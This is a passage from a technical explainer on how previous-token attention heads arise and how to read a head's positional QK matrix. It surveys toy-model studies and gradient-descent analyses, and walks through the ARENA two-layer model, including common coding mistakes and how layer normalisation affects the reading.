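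### What the helix leaves open

The helix is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because PCA can create such shapes. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Shinn's result that smooth signals shifted in time produce oscillating principal components even if nothing in the data oscillates. Plotting one such component against another can give a circle or a spiral. Positional embeddings that merely changed smoothly with position might therefore look like a helix.

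Farrell's dot products do not depend on PCA, so their oscillation is better evidence, but it may show only that the model has packed many positions into few dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues began with 150 vectors arranged in a ring, each similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to the rest. When they compressed the vectors into five dimensions, the similarities began to oscillate with distance. They call this ringing and cite GPT-2's positional embeddings as an early example. Ringing does little harm to attention, because the softmax suppresses the secondary peaks.

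Not every model has this periodic pattern. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, compared learned positional embeddings across several families of models. The similarities oscillate in GPT-2 and in the 350-million-parameter version of OPT, a family trained on general text, but other OPT models don't show this pattern. In the largest Galactica model they examined, which was trained on academic papers, similarity falls more steadily with distance. All these models need word order, so a model can evidently represent it without strong oscillation.

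A visible helix may also vary too slowly to single out the previous token. Suppose it makes five turns over 1,024 positions, or about 0.03 radians per token. Rotating by one step then gives the previous token a score less than 0.0005 higher than the current token's, and putting 90 percent of the attention on the previous token requires multiplying the scores by about 6,000. A sharp previous-token head would need either some help from content or faster variation, which could lie in the smaller components that a three-dimensional plot leaves out.

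The shape of the embeddings also doesn't determine how a head uses them. If a head rotates a slow helix by a quarter turn rather than one step, its scores rise steadily towards the current token instead of peaking at the previous one. The two heads differ only in their QK matrices.

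## Toy transformers that learn to look one token back

An untrained head has no preference for the previous token, so the large values on the sub-diagonal must come from training. Several researchers have tracked how these values arise in small models trained on artificial tasks, where they know in advance which earlier position matters.

### Copying the previous token

The simplest such task is to output the previous token. Liu (2026), in *Sparse attention 4*, trained a model with one attention layer, no MLP and learned positional embeddings. Each sequence had four tokens from a vocabulary of 30, and at the fourth token the model had to output the third. The embeddings had two dimensions. The model learned the task fairly well but not perfectly, and it failed without positional embeddings.

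During training, the positional embedding of the third position moved in one direction and the other three moved in the opposite direction, roughly along the line through $u = (1, 1)$. The learned QK matrix was

$$W_Q W_K^T = \begin{pmatrix} -0.41 & 1.35 \\ 0.19 & -2.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

If position $i$ lies at $c_i u$ and position $j$ at $c_j u$, their unscaled score is $c_i c_j$ times the sum of the four entries, or $-1.12\, c_i c_j$. The score is positive only when $c_i$ and $c_j$ have opposite signs. The fourth position has a positive coefficient and only the third has a negative one, so the fourth attends mostly to the third.

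This solution works for only one query. The second position would have to attend to the first, but both lie on the positive side, so their score is negative. Liu's task trains a single row of the positional QK matrix, which only requires separating one position from the rest.

Liu also found that the model did worse with a larger vocabulary or a longer context and better with more embedding dimensions. Liu considers the need for extra dimensions inefficient, since one should be enough for the positions if the head compared them by something other than an inner product. But the same dimensions also have to keep 30 tokens apart, so the model probably uses some of the extra ones for that. In one run with 100 tokens and a high learning rate, the token embeddings kept changing places and the loss spiked, although the positional embeddings had separated as before. A high loss on this task therefore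 doesn't mean that the previous-token head is missing.

### A list of neighbouring positions

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) uses a task that needs a previous-token head at many positions but never directly requires the model to output the previous token. The sequences are 256 characters long and mostly follow the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare. In each sequence, a few trigger characters each have a fixed successor, which is chosen separately for every sequence. If "q" is followed by "m" the first time, it is followed by "m" every time, so the model can predict the later cases by induction. An ordinary two-layer transformer with one head per layer predicted these successors with at least 95 percent accuracy after their first appearance, compared with about 55 percent for a one-layer model.

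To see what the weights had learned, Bietti and colleagues simplified the model. They froze the token and positional embeddings at random values in 128 dimensions, added them together in the usual way, and fixed $W_Q$ as the identity matrix. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so a matrix can store pairs of them as a sum of outer products. The first-layer matrix that solves the task is, in row notation,

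$$W_Q W_K^T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t^T\, p_{t-1}$$

Each term links one position to the position before it. Multiplying by $p_i$ and $p_j$ gives the score

$$p_i\, W_Q W_K^T\, p_j^T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} (p_i\, p_t^T)(p_{t-1}\, p_j^T)$$

The first bracket is close to 1 when $t = i$ and close to 0 otherwise. The second is close to 1 when $t - 1 = j$. The sum is therefore about 1 when $j = i - 1$ and about 0 otherwise, so the positional QK matrix has entries close to 1 on its sub-diagonal. The token embeddings are nearly orthogonal to the positional ones, so they contribute little.

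The hand-written rotation applies one rule to every position, whereas this matrix stores 255 separate pairs. This makes it noisier, because 256 vectors can't all be orthogonal in 128 dimensions. For random vectors of this size, the score of a wrong pair typically differs from 0 by about 0.18. The previous token still usually gets the highest score, but the head has to scale up the scores to attend to it sharply.

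The head also has to learn a list entry by entry, and what it learns about position 10 does not help it at position 200. In the experiments, the first 64 positions learned to favour their predecessors much faster than later ones did, and the sub-diagonal was still weaker at late positions when training ended. Bietti and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which a trigger usually first appears early in the sequence, so a previous-token head that works there is enough to solve the task.

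Freezing so many weights makes the model easy to interpret but unlike a normal transformer. Bietti and colleagues therefore also trained a version with learned embeddings, a nonlinear MLP and layer normalisation, and its weights came to store the same pairs. With four heads per layer, one first-layer head did most of the attending to previous tokens, while several second-layer heads shared the task of induction.

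### Why the gradient favours the sub-diagonal

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that gradient descent finds these entries in a simplified two-layer attention-only model. In the case relevant here, each token depends on the one before it, and the transition probability $\pi(b \mid a)$ is the chance that token $b$ follows token $a$. Every sequence has its own random set of transition probabilities, so the model must estimate them from the sequence itself. The last token is drawn at random, and the model predicts what follows it.

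Their model gives every token and every position its own coordinate, and appends each head's output to the residual stream instead of adding it. They show that any attention-only transformer can be rewritten in this form. The part of the first-layer matrix that compares positions is then exactly $P W_Q W_K^T P^T$, so gradient descent changes the positional QK matrix directly. The two forms compute the same function, but an ordinary model may train differently.

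Write $s_i$ for the token at position $i$, $c$ for the last token and $A_{ij}$ for the first-layer attention weights, which start out uniform. The second-layer head starts with a weak tendency, of strength $\beta$, to attend to positions whose first-layer output contains $c$. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The second-layer score of position $i$ is $\beta$ times the attention that $i$ pays to copies of $c$.
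2. Since $\beta$ is small, the model predicts each token $b$ at about its overall frequency $\mu(b)$, with a little extra weight for the tokens at high-scoring positions.
3. Suppose position $i$ now attends slightly more to position $j$. If $s_j$ happens to be $c$, the prediction shifts towards $s_i$. This lowers the loss on average if $s_i$ is more common after $c$ than elsewhere.
4. Averaged over sequences and last tokens, the benefit of attending from $i$ to $j$ is proportional to

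$$G_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(s_i \mid s_j)}{\mu(s_i)}\right] - 1$$

The fraction compares how often $s_i$ comes right after $s_j$ with how often it occurs in general. If the two positions are unrelated, the fraction averages 1 and $G_{ij}$ is 0. If $j = i - 1$, the two tokens are neighbours, so common transitions turn up more often and the average is above 1. $G_{ij}$ then equals the chi-squared mutual information, which measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. Tokens farther back affect $s_i$ only through the tokens in between, so they can't carry more information about it than the token just before it does. Nichani and colleagues use this to prove that $G_{ij}$ is largest at the previous token.

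An invented language with two letters shows the effect. In half of its sequences each letter repeats the one before it 90 percent of the time, and in the other half it differs from it 90 percent of the time. The values of $G_{ij}$ are:

| Offset | Repeating sequences | Alternating sequences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0.00 |
| 1 (previous token) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
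| 2 | 0.51 | −0.51 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The previous token has the largest value because it is informative in both kinds of sequence. If all the sequences were repeating, the current token would have the largest value instead. The proof excludes this case with the assumption that, averaged over all sequences, every transition is equally likely.

The softmax turns this benefit into a change in the scores. Each step of gradient descent changes the score of key $j$ in row $i$ in proportion to

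$$\beta\, A_{ij}\left(G_{ij} - \sum_{k \le i} A_{ik}\, G_{ik}\right)$$

A score rises if its benefit is above the row's weighted average and falls if it is below. The previous token has the largest benefit, so its attention weight grows, and a larger weight initially makes its score grow faster. Growth slows only when nearly all the head's attention is on that token. At the end of this stage, the total attention on other tokens is at most a constant divided by the sequence length.

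The formula gives a second reason why late positions learn slowly. With uniform attention, $A_{ij}$ starts at $1/i$, so the first steps are smaller in later rows. Bietti and colleagues derived a similar result for their own task. After one gradient step, the sub-diagonal entry in row $t$ is proportional to the probability that the trigger first appears at position $t - 1$, divided by $t$.

The large entries lie on the sub-diagonal because neighbouring tokens in the training data depend on each other. When Nichani and colleagues generated sequences in which each position depended on some other earlier position, the large entries appeared there instead. Over 20 random patterns of dependence, each with 20 positions, the first layer put an average of 84 percent of its attention on the right position. When each token depended on the two before it and the first layer had two heads, one head learned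 offset 1 and the other offset 2. The heads needed small random starting weights to learn different offsets, because identical heads would receive identical gradients.

In the proof, the first layer is trained while the second is held fixed, and then the reverse, using exact averages over all possible data. Experiments with a less restricted model produced the same pattern. However, a fixed table of positions can work only if the dependence is the same in every sequence. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* removes this condition and proves that a two-layer transformer with relative positional embeddings can infer from the sequence itself which tokens depend on which.

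### The previous-token head forms last

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* trained all the weights of a more ordinary model together. The model had two attention-only layers with one head each, and its learned positional embeddings were added to the residual stream. Each sequence had eight item-label pairs followed by a repeat of one of the items, and the model had to output that item's label. Each label therefore had to attend to the item just before it. The sequences started at random places among 32 positions, so almost every position held a label in some of them.

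After 300 training steps, the first layer's positional QK matrix had its large values on the sub-diagonal. The second layer's QK matrix and the output matrix each had their large values on a single diagonal, and the three matrices together formed the usual induction circuit. The result was this clean partly because the model's embeddings and heads had 2,048 dimensions for only 32 tokens and 32 positions, so many positions did not have to fit into a small head.

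The same study also analyzed a simpler model in which training from zero changes only 19 independent numbers. Only three grew large, which were $\alpha$ for attention from a label to its item in the first layer, $\beta$ for the match in the second, and $\gamma$ for the output. Training these three alone produced an induction head slightly faster than training all 19. Positions in this model are random vectors redrawn for each sequence, so the first layer can't memorize pairs of positions. A label's position vector is its item's with the two halves swapped, and the first layer learns this swap, which applies at every position, like the hand-written rotation.

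Of the three numbers, $\gamma$ always reaches 0.5 first, followed by $\beta$ and then $\alpha$. At the start, both heads average over all the tokens available to them. That average contains the right label, so the output layer can already improve its predictions by copying from the context. The second layer learns next, helped by the causal mask. Even under uniform attention, an item makes up a larger share of the average at its own label than at any later position, because the average at the label covers fewer tokens. This gives the second layer a weak signal about which label belongs to which item. Sharpening the first layer's attention helps much only after the second layer has begun to use that signal.

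For a context of $N$ pairs, the equations of the study link the growth of $\alpha$ to that of $\beta$:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = \frac{\beta\,(2N-2)}{e^{\alpha} + 2N - 2}\,\frac{d\beta}{dt}$$

When $N$ is large, the fraction is close to $\beta$, so $\alpha$ is roughly $\beta^2/2$, which is only about 0.125 when $\beta$ reaches 0.5. The time until all three numbers reach 0.5 grows with the square of $N$, so doubling the number of pairs makes the induction head take about four times as long to form. This proof assumes that the question is always about the last pair and that no position can attend to itself.

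Bietti and colleagues found the same order by freezing parts of their model. Training the two key matrices achieved nothing until the output matrix had learned its associations, and the second layer was easier to learn on its own than the first. Nichani and colleagues train the first layer first, which is consistent with the other results because they give the second layer its weak matching tendency $\beta$ at the start. In all three analyses, the gradient on the sub-diagonal is multiplied by the strength of the later match, so it is zero if no later head uses the previous token.

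### Learning the task without positional embeddings

All these models have positional vectors, but Liu, in *Sparse attention 2*, trained the one-layer copying model without any. On two-token sequences, it still learned to output the first token. Its QK matrix was close to a negative multiple of the identity and its token embeddings lay on a circle, so every token gave its lowest score to itself. With only two tokens visible, avoiding the current one means attending to the previous one.

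With longer sequences, the head still attends away from the current token but can't distinguish the earlier ones, for the same reason it can't distinguish two copies of "the". For four tokens and a vocabulary of 30, Liu puts the best possible perplexity at 20, compared with 30 for random guessing. A model that divided its probability evenly among the three earlier tokens would reach about 3, so 20 can't be a general limit. The lack of positions therefore explains only part of the poor result, and the rest probably comes from the model's small size.

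In *Real-Time Research Recording*, Nanda (2022) trained a toy transformer without positional embeddings to output the previous token and found that a second layer lets the model derive token positions. Nanda agreed with a commenter that this depends on the causal mask, because without the mask the model would treat all positions alike.

The mask can supply position through averaging. A head that attends evenly at position $n$ outputs the mean of $n$ value vectors. If these vectors are unrelated and centred on zero, the length of the mean shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it indicates how far along the text the model is. Neighbouring positions also average almost the same tokens, which produces the similarity between nearby vectors that Zuo and colleagues measured. Either length or similarity would let the second layer find the previous position, but the differences in length between neighbouring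 positions quickly become small. The mean is about 5 percent shorter at position 11 than at position 10, but only 0.5 percent shorter at position 101 than at position 100.

An MLP apparently helped Nanda's model. A viewer noticed what looked like fairly clean positional embeddings coming out of the first MLP layer, which suggests that this layer turned a weak positional signal into a usable one. The experiment was an informal demonstration, recorded live, of what Nanda called a small toy question. It does show that a head can attend by position in a model with no matrix $P$. The head's positional QK matrix can't be computed from the weights, so a researcher would have to run the model and collect the position signals from the first layer.

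## Reading the positional QK matrix in the ARENA exercise

In the "Intro to Mech Interp" chapter of ARENA, a training course in engineering for AI alignment, students take apart a trained two-layer attention-only model. This is harder than reading a toy model because the vocabulary is full-sized and nobody decided in advance which head would attend to the previous token or how.

arena-in-12-weeks' *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*, an independent companion to the chapter, gives the model's configuration. Each layer has 12 heads of 64 dimensions, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the model accepts up to 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,278. It has no layer normalisation. Its positional embeddings are learned and shortformer-style, so they reach only the queries and keys. arena-in-12-weeks adds that induction heads form two to three times earlier in training with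 this scheme, but describes no experiment behind the figure.

The trained weights are in callummcdougall's *attn_only_2L_half*, a 184-megabyte file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The model's dimensions imply about 84 million parameters, 77 million of them in the token embeddings and the final prediction matrix. Computing the positional QK matrix for one head requires only $P$ and that head's $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which together contain about 2 percent of the parameters.

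### Finding a candidate head

Students first run the model on a block of random tokens followed by a copy of that block. The companion's version has a BOS token and two copies of 20 random tokens, for 41 positions in total. In ordinary text, a head might look like a previous-token head because it attends from "York" to "New", when it is actually responding to the word pair. Such pairs are rare in random tokens. The block is repeated so that induction heads have an earlier copy to attend to.

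A student could inspect the attention patterns of all 24 heads by eye, but a score is quicker. *Opening the box*, from arena-in-12-weeks, describes a previous-token score, the average attention weight one step below the main diagonal. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.08 over 41 positions, so a previous-token head has to score far above that. In this model, head 0.7 (layer 0, head 7, counting from zero) is a prominent previous-token head, and heads 1.4 and 1.10 usually have strong induction scores.

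The BOS token shifts every absolute position by one but leaves the offsets unchanged, so the score needs no correction. The first entry is ambiguous, though, because the previous token at position 1 is the BOS token. A head that attends to BOS by default therefore gets the full score for that row.

A high score is a reason to check the weights but can't replace that check. arena-in-12-weeks warns that head 1.4 can look like an induction head on repeated tokens and like a first-token head on ordinary prose. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, another guide to the chapter, likewise treats attention patterns as clues and uses the QK matrix to check whether a head's structure supports the proposed explanation. The random-token run also tests only 40 of the model's 2,047 pairs of neighbouring positions, while the weights cover all of them.

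### From weights to a positional pattern

In Python, the whole calculation takes a few lines:

```python
P   = model.W_pos                  # 2048 x 768
W_Q = model.W_Q[0, 7]              # 768 x 64
W_K = model.W_K[0, 7]              # 768 x 64

scores  = (P @ W_Q) @ (P @ W_K).T  # 2048 x 2048
scores  = scores / 64 ** 0.5
future  = torch.ones_like(scores, dtype=torch.bool).triu(1)
pattern = scores.masked_fill(future, -torch.inf).softmax(dim=-1)

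corner  = pattern[:45, :45]
average = pattern.diagonal(-1).mean()
```

`P @ W_Q` contains the query that each position would produce if it held no token, and `P @ W_K` contains the corresponding keys. Multiplying the queries by the transposed keys gives the positional QK matrix, $P W_Q W_K^T P^T$. Computing the queries and keys first gives the same result as forming the 768 by 768 QK matrix first, with about a tenth of the arithmetic.

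The next three lines process the scores as the model does, dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, masking later positions and applying the softmax along each row. If position alone is enough to direct the head, the plotted corner has a bright stripe just below the main diagonal, and the average over all 2,047 sub-diagonal entries is high. A head that spread its attention evenly would average 0.0035.

That average can hide differences between rows. A value of 0.9 could mean 90 percent attention in every row, or perfect attention in the first nine tenths of the rows and none in the rest. The second case is plausible because the sub-diagonal in the toy model of Bietti and colleagues was weaker at late positions. Plotting the sub-diagonal entries against position distinguishes the two cases and shows whether row 1 is an exception. Row 1 is worth checking because Farrell found that the embedding of position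 0 in a similar model was unlike its neighbours.

### Mistakes that still give a plausible plot

Transposing the product is an easy mistake because the published formula and the code use different conventions. Elhage and colleagues write the QK matrix as $W_Q^T W_K$. The TransformerLens attention code, reproduced in *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026), multiplies by weights on the right and puts $W_Q$ on the left of the product, so rows are query positions and columns are key positions. With the library's shapes, the published formula gives a 64 by 64 matrix, and the next multiplication raises an error.

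Writing $W_K W_Q^T$ is more dangerous because the shapes fit. The table comes out transposed, so the mask deletes the scores for the previous token and leaves the scores for the next token, which it hid throughout training. The hand-written rotation, given enough frequencies, would then appear to attend to the current token. A head with a symmetric table would look exactly right, so the student would not notice the mistake.

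Forgetting to divide by 8 makes a weak head look strong. Suppose 100 tokens are visible and the previous token's score, after scaling, is 1 higher than all the others. That token gets 2.7 percent of the attention. Without the scaling, its lead is 8 and it appears to get 97 percent. The divisor is not always $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, because TransformerLens has settings that turn the scaling off or multiply the divisor by the layer number. Code meant for several models should therefore read the divisor from the model.

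Some students include a mask but apply it by multiplying the scores by a triangle of ones and zeros, which sets the future scores to 0 instead of minus infinity. Each future token then adds $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax denominator. If the previous token scores 8 and everything else scores 0, row 1 gives the previous token 59 percent of the attention instead of 99.97 percent, because 2,046 future tokens share the rest. Every later row also gives it 59 percent, whereas with a correct mask the figure would fall gradually from 99.97 percent to 59 percent. The error therefore shrinks as the number of future tokens falls, and disappears in the last row.

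Using `triu(0)` starts the mask one diagonal too low, so it also hides the current token. A head that splits its attention between the current and previous tokens would then look like a pure previous-token head. The mistake shows up in row 0, where every position is masked and the softmax is undefined. TransformerLens replaces undefined weights with zeros in its own attention patterns, so a student who copies that line won't see the undefined values in row 0.

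If the head is sharp, taking the softmax down the columns instead of along the rows still produces a stripe, so the plot looks fine even though the rows no longer sum to 1.

Using the wrong diagonal is usually easy to notice. In PyTorch, `diagonal(-1)` is the sub-diagonal, `diagonal(0)` measures attention to the current token, and `diagonal(1)` is fully masked, so its average is zero. Small indexing differences are harder to notice. According to arena-in-12-weeks, the diagonal that the ARENA notebook uses for its induction score includes two positions from the first copy of the block, where there is nothing to match yet. With blocks of 50 tokens, this lowers the score by a few percent but doesn't change the ranking of heads.

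Finally, the full table is too large to plot legibly. It has about 4.2 million cells, so on a screen 1,000 pixels wide each pixel covers roughly four of them, and the sub-diagonal merges with the main diagonal. The reader then can't tell a previous-token head from a current-token head, which is the one distinction that matters here. A corner of 45 by 45 positions is readable and is the largest square the companion's plotting tool accepts. But early positions have few competing keys, so the top-left corner makes the head look better at attending to the previous token than it is. A second window around position 1,500 is a fairer test, provided the student cuts it out after the softmax, because cutting it out earlier would remove 1,500 competing keys from every row.

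### Checking against the running model

Most of these mistakes show up when the student compares the calculation with the model's output. The companion has code for a version of this check. It takes the queries and keys of head 1.4 from a real run, applies the scaling, mask and softmax by hand, and prints the largest difference between the result and the model's attention pattern. It also prints the row sums, which should be 1, and the total weight on future tokens, which should be 0.

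That check covers the steps after the scores but not the multiplication by $P$. To test the whole calculation, a student can set every token embedding to zero and run the model. The first layer then receives only the positional embeddings, so head 0.7's pattern should match the calculated one up to rounding error.

If the two differ and the code looks right, the query bias is a likely cause. TransformerLens gives every head a query bias $b_Q$ that starts at zero and can change in training, but its built-in QK matrix contains only $W_Q$ and $W_K^T$. Replacing `P @ W_Q` with `P @ W_Q + model.b_Q[0, 7]` completes the calculation. The key bias can be left out because the softmax cancels it.

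A sequence that repeats one token throughout gives a similar test without altering the model. *Contextual Attention Heads in the First Layer of GPT 2* defines a head's positional pattern as the attention it would pay if every token were the same. The match isn't exact. If $x$ is the repeated token's embedding, the terms $x W_Q W_K^T x^T$ and $p_i W_Q W_K^T x^T$ are constant along each row and cancel in the softmax, but $x W_Q W_K^T p_j^T$ remains because it depends on the key's position. Like an extra query bias, this term changes each key's score by the same amount for every query. Repeating the test with several tokens shows how much this matters. In GPT-2 small, *Contextual Attention Heads* found that the overall character of each first-layer head's pattern stayed the same whatever the current token was.

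### Comparing head 0.7 with its neighbours

The stripe for head 0.7 is weak evidence of previous-token attention if every head produces one. The positional embeddings might cause such stripes, because neighbouring positions tend to have similar vectors, as Farrell found in a similar model. A head whose QK matrix only preserved those similarities would favour the nearest tokens rather than the previous one specifically.

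The natural control is to run the same code on the other 11 heads of layer 0. All 12 heads share $P$, the scaling and the mask, so any difference between them comes from $W_Q$, $W_K$ and the query bias. If head 0.7 has a sharp stripe and most of the others don't, the stripe comes from that head's own parameters. If all 12 have one, the student should suspect the code or the embeddings. A couple of other heads with similar stripes wouldn't indicate a problem, since a layer may well contain more than one previous-token head.

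The expected patterns for the other heads are less certain. *Positional Kernels of Attention Heads* describes first-layer patterns in other models that concentrate on nearby tokens, decay slowly with distance or stay almost uniform. It recommends comparing such patterns after the softmax, because two heads with very different raw scores can produce the same attention pattern.

The baseline for the comparison depends on how many positions the student averages over. A head that spreads its attention evenly has a sub-diagonal average of 0.0035 over the whole table but 0.025 over the first 200 positions, because early tokens have fewer tokens to attend to. Comparing the twelve heads therefore requires averaging each one over the same range of positions.

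A student can also replace $W_Q$ and $W_K$ with random matrices of the same size. The head then has no learned rule for shifting positions, so a consistent stripe would point to a mistake.

### Tracing the induction head's keys

The positional pattern shows where head 0.7 looks. The exercise then asks whether the induction heads in the second layer use what it copies.

To test this, the student splits the input of head 1.4 into its sources. At every position, that input is the sum of 14 vectors: the token embedding, the positional embedding and the outputs of the 12 first-layer heads. (Any output bias of the first layer adds a constant fifteenth.) Writing them as $u_i^{(1)}$ to $u_i^{(14)}$, and using primes for head 1.4's matrices, the score before scaling is

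$$\sqrt{d_{head}}\; s_{ij} = \sum_{a=1}^{14} \sum_{b=1}^{14} u_i^{(a)}\, W_Q' W_K'^T\, u_j^{(b)T}$$

For the 41-token run, this gives 196 tables of 41 by 41 scores, one for each pairing of a query source with a key source. Apart from biases, the tables add up exactly to the model's scores, so a student who has mislabelled or omitted a source will find out at once.

If the usual account of induction is right, the table that pairs the token embedding on the query side with head 0.7's output on the key side stands out, with a stripe of strong scores 19 cells to the left of the main diagonal. For a token in the second copy, the token 19 positions earlier is the one that followed its first appearance. Strong scores in this table are direct evidence of K-composition, because the part of the key that produces the match came from head 0.7.

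Some of the 196 tables may contain large numbers that are nearly constant along each row, and these have no effect on attention. Subtracting each row's mean before measuring the spread keeps these tables from ranking too high.

The positional reading also makes it possible to write this table without running the model. If head 0.7 puts all its attention on the previous token, its output at position $j$ is $x_{j-1} W_V W_O$, and the matching part of the score becomes

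$$x_i\; W_Q' W_K'^T\, (W_V W_O)^T\, x_{j-1}^T$$

This score should be large when the tokens at $i$ and $j-1$ are the same. A table of scores for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary would have 2.5 billion entries, so students keep the product as a chain of small matrices and compute only some of the rows. In each row, they check whether the token's score with itself is the highest. The prediction assumes that head 0.7 attends only to the previous token, and any attention it gives to other tokens makes the match less clear.

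None of this shows that the circuit improves predictions. To test that, *Opening the box* recommends ablation, which means removing a head's output and measuring the loss on the second copy. The student compares the loss of the intact model with the loss after removing the candidate head and after removing a low-scoring head from the same search. Removing head 0.7 should increase the loss much more than removing a first-layer head that doesn't attend to the previous token. Replacing an output with zeros is a crude intervention, because later heads may never have received such an input in training.

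The other tables probably matter somewhat too. In a similar model studied by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the minimal account of induction fell well short of explaining the model's behavior, so a clean stripe in one table may not explain most of the behavior here.

### When the reading is exact

In the ARENA model, the position-position term is exact in both layers because the model doesn't normalise the residual stream before computing queries and keys. With the query bias included, the resulting pattern is exactly the attention pattern of a first-layer head when the token embeddings are zero. On real text, the three terms that involve token embeddings also contribute to the attention scores, and they can move attention away from the previous token.

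The positional term stays exact even in a shortformer-style model with layer normalisation, where only the content is rescaled. This is because TransformerLens adds the positional embeddings after normalising the residual stream, immediately before multiplying by $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The attention code applies no further normalisation before that multiplication. A comment in TransformerLens could suggest otherwise, because it describes the input to the queries and keys as the residual stream plus the positional embeddings, without mentioning that the residual stream is already normalised.

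Layer normalisation usually ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned weight, and TransformerLens by default folds these weights into the matrices that follow when it loads a pretrained model. Shortformer-style embeddings are added after that multiplication, so the folded $W_Q$ and $W_K$ would wrongly rescale $P$ by these weights. The student can avoid this by loading the model without folding, or by dividing each coordinate of $P$ by the corresponding weight.

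GPT-2 adds its positional embeddings first and normalises the sum. Leaving out the learned weights, the positional term becomes

$$\frac{\tilde{p}_i\, W_Q W_K^T\, \tilde{p}_j^T}{\sigma_i\, \sigma_j}$$

Here $\tilde{p}_i$ is the positional embedding minus the mean of its entries, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the entries of $x_i + p_i$. Both scaling factors depend on the text. The query's factor $\sigma_i$ is the same for the whole row, so it only makes attention sharper or flatter. The key's factor $\sigma_j$ varies between keys, so it can change which token gets the most attention. A constant added to every positional score in a row also no longer cancels in the softmax, because it is divided by a different $\sigma_j$ for each key.

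In practice, treating the scale as constant may introduce only a small error. *Contextual Attention Heads* does so for GPT-2 small's first layer, where it reports that the scale stays between 0.15 and 0.175. Suppose that using the midpoint, 0.1625, gives the previous token a score of 8 and each of 99 other tokens a score of 0. The previous token then gets 97 percent of the attention. If its true scale is anywhere in that range and the query's is at the midpoint, it actually gets between 94 and 98 percent. The estimate would be less reliable for a head that scores the previous token closer to the others.

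TransformerLens includes code for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, newer language models that normalise the queries and keys after the multiplication by $W_Q$ and $W_K$. No choice of order can correct for this step, because any positional vector added to the input would already be mixed with the content, and the size of the mixture would set the scale of both the positional and content parts.

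## When token content changes where the head looks

The score terms that involve tokens can shift a previous-token head's attention well away from the positional pattern. Two studies measured this in trained two-layer attention-only models. Farrell ran one model on positions without tokens and on tokens without positions, and Redwood Research replaced parts of another model's computation with values from unrelated text.

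### Positions without tokens, tokens without positions

In *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, Farrell studied head 0.3 of the two-layer model in TransformerLens, the model whose positional embeddings seem to form a helix. Farrell first averaged the head's attention over 500 batches of random tokens, each sequence starting with a BOS token. Further runs used only the positional embeddings or only the token embeddings. With the current token at position 8, the results were:

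| Input | Attention from position 8 |
|---|---|
| Positions only | practically all on position 7, the previous token |
| Tokens only | practically all on position 0, the BOS token |
| Both | mostly split between positions 0 and 7, with about 0.07 each on positions 6 and 8 |

The position-only scores have the shape that the hand-written rotation predicts. The previous token scores highest, and the current token and the token two back come next with nearly equal scores.

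In the tokens-only run, every key except BOS gets about the same mean score because the effects of random tokens average out. BOS is the same token every time, and its mean score is much higher. With eight other tokens at equal scores, BOS would need a scaled score 6.7 higher than theirs to get 99 percent of the attention. Its higher score must come from the content-content term because the input has no positions: the key of BOS matches the query of almost any token. The positional QK matrix omits this effect, although it is present in every text that starts with BOS.

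According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.loading_from_pretrained module*, heads often use the first position as a resting place and lose information from the token there. The library therefore adds a BOS token by default, even for models trained without one.

Attending to BOS probably does little harm in a previous-token head. BOS at position 0 has the same value vector in every text, so attending to it weakens the copy of the previous token without mixing in another word. Attending to positions 6 and 8 also mixes other words into the head's output.

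### Why the tokens flatten the peak

Adding token content also lowered the attention peak at the previous token. BOS taking a share of the attention only partly explains the drop, because Farrell's plot of average scores before the softmax already showed a smaller gap between the previous token and its neighbours.

An exact sum of the four terms can't explain this. Averaged over random tokens, the content-content and position-content terms add about the same amount to every key except BOS, so they leave the height of the peak unchanged. The content-position term varies from key to key, but its average is the same for every query, so it can't flatten a peak that moves with the query.

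Layer normalisation can explain the difference if the model applies it to $x_i + p_i$. Removing the token embedding leaves a shorter vector, so normalisation makes the positional part larger. Suppose a token embedding is twice as long as a positional embedding and at right angles to it. Their sum is then $\sqrt{5}$ times as long as the positional embedding alone. This factor applies to both the query and the key, so the position-position term is five times as large in the position-only run as in a normal one. A lead of 10 in the attention scores without tokens would become a lead of 2 with them. A lead of 2 gives the previous token about seven times as much attention as each neighbour. If the previous token got about half of the attention, each neighbour would get about 0.07, which would match Farrell's figure.

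The TransformerLens notes in *further comments* suggest accounting for the normalisation scale for anything that makes up a good fraction of the residual vector's length, as the token embeddings very likely do.

This explanation requires the positional embeddings to be in the residual stream before normalisation. The model's configuration should show whether they are. In TransformerLens, the setting `positional_embedding_type` is `standard` if positions go into the residual stream and `shortformer` if they reach only the queries and keys (*Coverage for transformer_lens/config/HookedTransformerConfig.py*). Farrell doesn't report the setting, but the flattened peak suggests `standard`.

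*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, which studies a model from the same family, gives similar evidence. The researchers swapped positional embeddings between tokens and had to account for positional embeddings leaking through the outputs of first-layer heads, which could not happen with Shortformer-style embeddings.

A student can check how any model handles positions and normalisation by printing `model.cfg.positional_embedding_type` and `model.cfg.normalization_type`. If the model adds positions first and normalises afterwards, a position-only run makes its heads look too sharp. A better method is to compute the positional scores from the weights and divide them by the typical scale of $x_i + p_i$ on real text. The ARENA model avoids this problem because it has no layer normalisation.

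Short test sequences may also exaggerate the positional term. Farrell found in *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* that the embeddings of early positions have substantially larger norms than those of later ones. The term grows with the norms of both embeddings, so position may affect the head's attention more strongly at position 8 than at position 800.

### The step from position 1 to position 0

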